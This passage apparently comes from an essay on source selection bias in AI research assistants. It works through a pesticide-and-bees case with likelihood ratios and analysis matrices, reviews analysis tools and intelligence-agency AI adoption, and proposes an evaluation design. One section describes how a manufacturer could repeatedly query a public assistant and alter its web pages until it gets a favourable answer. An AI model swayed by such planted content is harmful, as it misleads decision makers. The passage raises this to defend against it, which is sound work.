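Rating the sources makes a bigger difference. The maker has full access to its own results and a strong motive to publish the good ones. Because one company paid for six of the studies, the assistant treats them as a group, like agents who may all work for the same service. If there is a 10 percent chance that the maker would have published six reassuring studies whatever the truth, their combined ratio is

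(0.9 × 0.8⁶ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.2⁶ + 0.1) = 0.336/0.100, or about 3.4,

instead of 4⁶ = 4,096. The university's study adds a factor of 4 in favor of safety, and the two bumblebee studies a factor of 16 against it. The odds of safety are now 3.4 × 4/16, or about 0.85 to 1, and the probability of harm is 54 percent.

The ACH matrix then shows that the question was too broad. Honeybees are about as likely to survive for four days whether or not the pesticide leaves bumblebees with fewer queens, so the seven honeybee studies have a ratio of about 1 for bumblebees. Based on the other two studies, the probability of harm to bumblebees is 94 percent (16 to 1). For honeybees, only the seven honeybee studies are relevant, and the probability of harm is 7 percent.

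Before searching, the assistant noted that the regulator's register should list every safety study the maker submitted. The register lists eight, and the two it cannot find both measured bumblebees. Their absence might set off a deception alarm, but the maker could have an innocent reason for not publishing them. The assistant looks further, finds nothing, and works out how much the missing studies could change its estimate. If both found no harm and the minister trusted them fully, the odds of harm to bumblebees would fall from 16:1 to even.

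Finally, the assistant keeps a caveat from the two bumblebee papers, which covered only oilseed rape fields in one region. The minister receives this:

> The pesticide very likely leaves bumblebees with fewer new queens near treated oilseed rape. Only two studies have measured this, both in the same region. The pesticide very likely does not harm honeybees, but its maker paid for six of the seven studies behind this conclusion. The maker also gave the regulator two more bumblebee studies, which are not public. If both found no harm, the conclusion about bumblebees would be no more likely to be true than false. The ministry should ask the regulator for these two studies.

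Leaving out any one check would have damaged this answer:

| Check left out | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Root tracing | Seven documents count as seven studies, so the odds of harm to bumblebees are 16,384 to 1 instead of 16 to 1 |
| Source ratings | The odds that honeybees are safe are 16,384 to 1 instead of 13 to 1 |
| Matrix | The minister gets one answer for all bees, a 54 percent probability of harm |
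| Search for gaps | Nobody asks for the two missing studies |
| Caveats | The result seems to apply to every crop and region |

The figures still depend on guesses. If a study is right 70 percent of the time instead of 80, the probability of harm to bumblebees is 84 percent.

### A searcher that does not know the hypothesis

The minister would never have learned about the bumblebees if the assistant had searched only for evidence on the answer it already favored. Chen and Koudas found that a model's searches lean toward brands it would recommend anyway, and Allen and Peterson found that a user's wording can change a model's estimate. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by not telling the person who measures the results which patients received the drug. An assistant can do the same by dividing the work among separate copies of a model, each with only the information it needs:

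| Role | What it receives | What the system withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The minister's question | Any running total of the evidence |
| Searcher | Neutral requests, such as "find studies of this pesticide and any kind of bee" | The question, the hypotheses and the draft |
| Reader | One document, with the publisher's name hidden | The other documents |
| Tracer | All the documents and their credits | The draft |
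| Calculator (ordinary software) | The readers' ratings and the tracer's groups | The minister's preferences |
| Checker | The draft and the sources | The writer's reasoning |

The searcher matters most, because the other roles can work only with what it finds. The planner should write requests for every hypothesis and give each the same search budget. Since the searcher cannot judge when the evidence is sufficient, it also needs a fixed stopping rule, such as stopping after 20 pages in a row lead to no new study. Separating the roles this way is hard for human teams, because a colleague who has read the draft cannot forget it, but software can start a fresh copy of the model each time.

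A careless request, such as "find studies showing a loss of bumblebee queens" instead of "find studies that counted bumblebee queens", can still reveal the hypothesis. Withholding the hypothesis also doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and every copy of the model would probably share the same biases. An uninformed searcher may also overlook a clue whose importance depends on the question. The planner can read the results and send new requests, but that lets early findings influence later searches again. The argument for this design is inferred from experiments on other problems. Testing it directly would require giving the same questions to informed and uninformed searchers and comparing the studies they find.

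### Systems that combine some of the checks

The opposite approach is to tell a searcher the conclusion and ask for evidence against it. *Breaking Past AI's Confirmation Bias* (Shea, 2021) argues that AI is good at finding more of what analysts already know but not what they never thought to look for. The paper, published by the American research organization MITRE, describes two remedies. One uses software that groups documents by topic to point out subjects outside the original investigation. In the bee case, this might have turned up a group of papers on bumblebee queens. The other links a search engine to a structured argument, so that an analyst can look for documents that support or contradict a hypothesis. The paper also suggests building ACH into search engines. It proposes these ideas without testing them, and it predates today's assistants.

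An assistant could have an uninformed searcher gather the main body of evidence and an informed one look for what the first missed. The assistant should record which search found each study, because a study found only by searching for harm is not part of a representative sample, although its findings still count as evidence.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, has a program with a similar purpose. The software described in IARPA's *REASON* is intended to read an analyst's draft, point to important evidence the analyst had not considered, and help determine which explanation has the strongest support. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* presents the program as a way to avoid another Curveball, though this too is a goal rather than a result.

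GroundWork, the program in which a user and a language model share a matrix, is more developed. Vink and colleagues based it on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument, which separates the evidence for a claim from the warrant, the often unstated rule that makes the evidence relevant. The ordinary summary for the minister would rely on the warrant that whatever is safe for honeybees is safe for all bees, and writing that warrant down makes its weakness obvious.

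The language model in GroundWork can only suggest changes to the argument, and a person must accept them before they take effect. In one demonstration, a lawyer examines whether the U.S. Air Force's failure to report a man's criminal record caused a mass shooting. When she sets aside the evidence from an inspector general's report, the claim loses half its support. The minister's staff could set aside the maker's six studies in the same way.

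Vink and colleagues have not compared GroundWork with other ways of working, but the four experts who saw it in guided sessions pointed out that the matrix does not show how much weight a supporting document deserves. The attorney, for example, gives a supreme court ruling precedence over lower court rulings, and the immunologist discounts papers that have not passed peer review. GroundWork also works from a fixed set of documents, and its designers leave the search for missing evidence to future work.

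Some developers have tried to automate the whole analysis with a team of AI agents. In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, Dimyanoglu (2026) describes building one as a weekend project and notes that structured techniques normally take a trained group a long time. His answer, given in the title, is "Apparently Not", but a weekend project is weak evidence about what a better-funded system could do. Larger tests of AgentCDM and the media bias detector described earlier supplied the possible answers or the sentences to judge, so they did not measure whether the systems could find the right documents.

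### How intelligence agencies are adopting AI

The agencies are adopting AI without waiting for such evidence. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced plans for AI "coworkers" in the agency's analysis software. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said they would draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human was involved in writing the report, and that the agency aims to put AI coworkers in all its analysis software within two years.

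Ellis also said the tools would help triage information, which means helping to decide what analysts look at first. Source selection bias can enter at this point, and checking the finished draft against the agency's standards might not reveal it.

Other tools already do similar work. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform that uses language models to summarize large amounts of public information. The National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief says AI can speed up work that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). CIA director John Ratcliffe has said the agency cannot wait for a "risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

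In 2026, *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, published arguments for both speed and caution. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without major changes intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, is more worried about how fast digital tools affect judgement. He argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that software that rewards speed and easily readable results gradually makes it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or withhold a conclusion. He calls these pressures "selection effects" and says they rarely cause immediate errors.

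Edmondson's selection effects are broader than source selection bias because they concern how analysts think as well as what they read. He argues for these effects but doesn't measure them. If he is right that the harm seldom shows up right away, an agency that corrects itself only after visible mistakes could go wrong for a long time.

### Where the comparison with intelligence work breaks down

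Martin's *ai and expertise*, which also appeared in *Studies in Intelligence* under a pen name, describes intelligence as a task in which decision makers rely on others both to gather information and to interpret it. An intelligence agency gathers information by recruiting sources, photographing missile sites and intercepting messages. An AI research assistant usually only interprets what other people have chosen to publish.

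The officer who met the dock worker could ask who had told him what was in the crates. An assistant reading a web page usually cannot question its author, and it has no collector to send for the missing bumblebee studies. Agencies face similar limits, as the CIA did when Germany refused to let it question Curveball. But the assistant's user may have powers that the assistant lacks. A minister can ask the regulator for the two studies, so the summary should end with a specific request as well as a warning that evidence is missing.

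Adversaries of a public assistant can also test their deceptions more easily than wartime deceivers could. In the Midway water ruse, which Arena Magazine's *Always Listening* also recounts, the Americans had to intercept Japanese messages to learn that their false report had worked. The pesticide's maker can ask the assistant the minister's question, read the answer, change its web pages and ask again. If each change has a 2 percent chance of producing the answer the maker wants, 100 changes have an 87 percent chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

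A private assistant inside the ministry is harder to probe, though less so if it uses the same model and search engine as a public one. Random variation in the searches would make each trial less informative, but the maker could repeat its trials. The ministry can use the same method to defend itself, by regularly asking the public assistant important questions and investigating when the answers change without a new study to explain it.

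A widely used assistant can also cause many decision makers to miss the same evidence. Suppose 20 countries are considering the pesticide, and any adviser has a 10 percent chance of missing the bumblebee studies. If each country has its own independent adviser, two will miss the studies on average, and disagreement from the other 18 will give them a reason to look again. If all 20 rely on one assistant with the same 10 percent chance, the average is still two, but either every country misses the studies or none does. If they all miss them, no country will have a differing assessment that could reveal the mistake.

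An assistant's answers vary from one run to the next, so its users would not all make exactly the same errors. But they would still share its search index and its preferences among publishers. American agencies had a similar problem when they all relied on Curveball. One advantage of a shared assistant is that correcting its blind spot helps every user at once.

### A fair test of the whole system

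In a review, RAND found that American intelligence agencies had made little effort to check whether structured techniques improve analysis. Researchers could avoid repeating this omission by testing an assistant on invented questions with known answers. For each question, they would decide whether an imaginary pesticide harms bees, generate study results with known error rates, write them up as papers, press releases and news articles, and put these in a private search engine. The models could not remember the answer from training, because the pesticide does not exist.

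The researchers would then control which documents the assistant could find. In some sets, the available studies would be a random sample. In others, a language barrier or a registry missing from the index would hide some studies by accident. In the rest, an imaginary manufacturer would withhold bad results or flood the search engine with copies. Because the researchers would know the selection rule, they could determine how confident a perfect reasoner would be and whether the assistant's conclusion is true.

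An assistant with a search plan, source ratings, root tracing, a matrix, a deception alarm and caveat tracking has six checks. Testing every combination would take 2⁶ = 64 versions. A smaller design uses 14: one with no checks, six with a single check, one with all six, and six with all but one. The last six matter because some checks work only when combined with others. In the bee case, root tracing alone left the probability of harm at 0.1 percent, but without root tracing the matrix would have made the assistant far too confident.

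The test also needs a plain assistant with the same time and money as the full version. Otherwise, a gain from reading more pages could look like a benefit of the checks. Researchers would need about 350 document sets per version to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if correct answers rose from 60 to 70 percent. Testing every version on the same sets would probably reduce that number.

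Most sets should be clean, because too many deceptive ones make suspicious systems look good. Suppose the checks correct 60 percent of the answers that biased documents would have spoiled, but spoil 5 percent of good answers.

| Biased sets per 1,000 | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 25 | 275 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 50 | 30 | 48 | −18 |

The same system looks excellent in the first row and does harm in the last, so researchers should report corrections and false alarms separately. A ministry can then apply its own estimate of how common biased evidence is.

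Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, recommend choosing the measures before building a system and basing them on the real consequences of errors. Approving a harmful pesticide, for example, may do more or less damage than banning a safe one. Ish and colleagues also show that the value of software that directs analysts' attention depends on how people use it. If an assistant raises 20 alarms a month and the ministry's staff can investigate five, the other 15 may accomplish nothing. The researchers should record the staff time each version requires and the cost of its searches and model calls.

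Two further trials would cover what the automatic scores leave out. In one, officials would receive randomly assigned reports from different versions of the assistant and decide what to do about the pesticide. Their decisions would show whether they notice the gaps and caveats. In the other, a separate team would play the manufacturer. It would ask the assistant 0, 10 or 100 questions and then choose which true studies to publish. Comparing the team's success across these limits would measure how much an adversary gains from querying the assistant.
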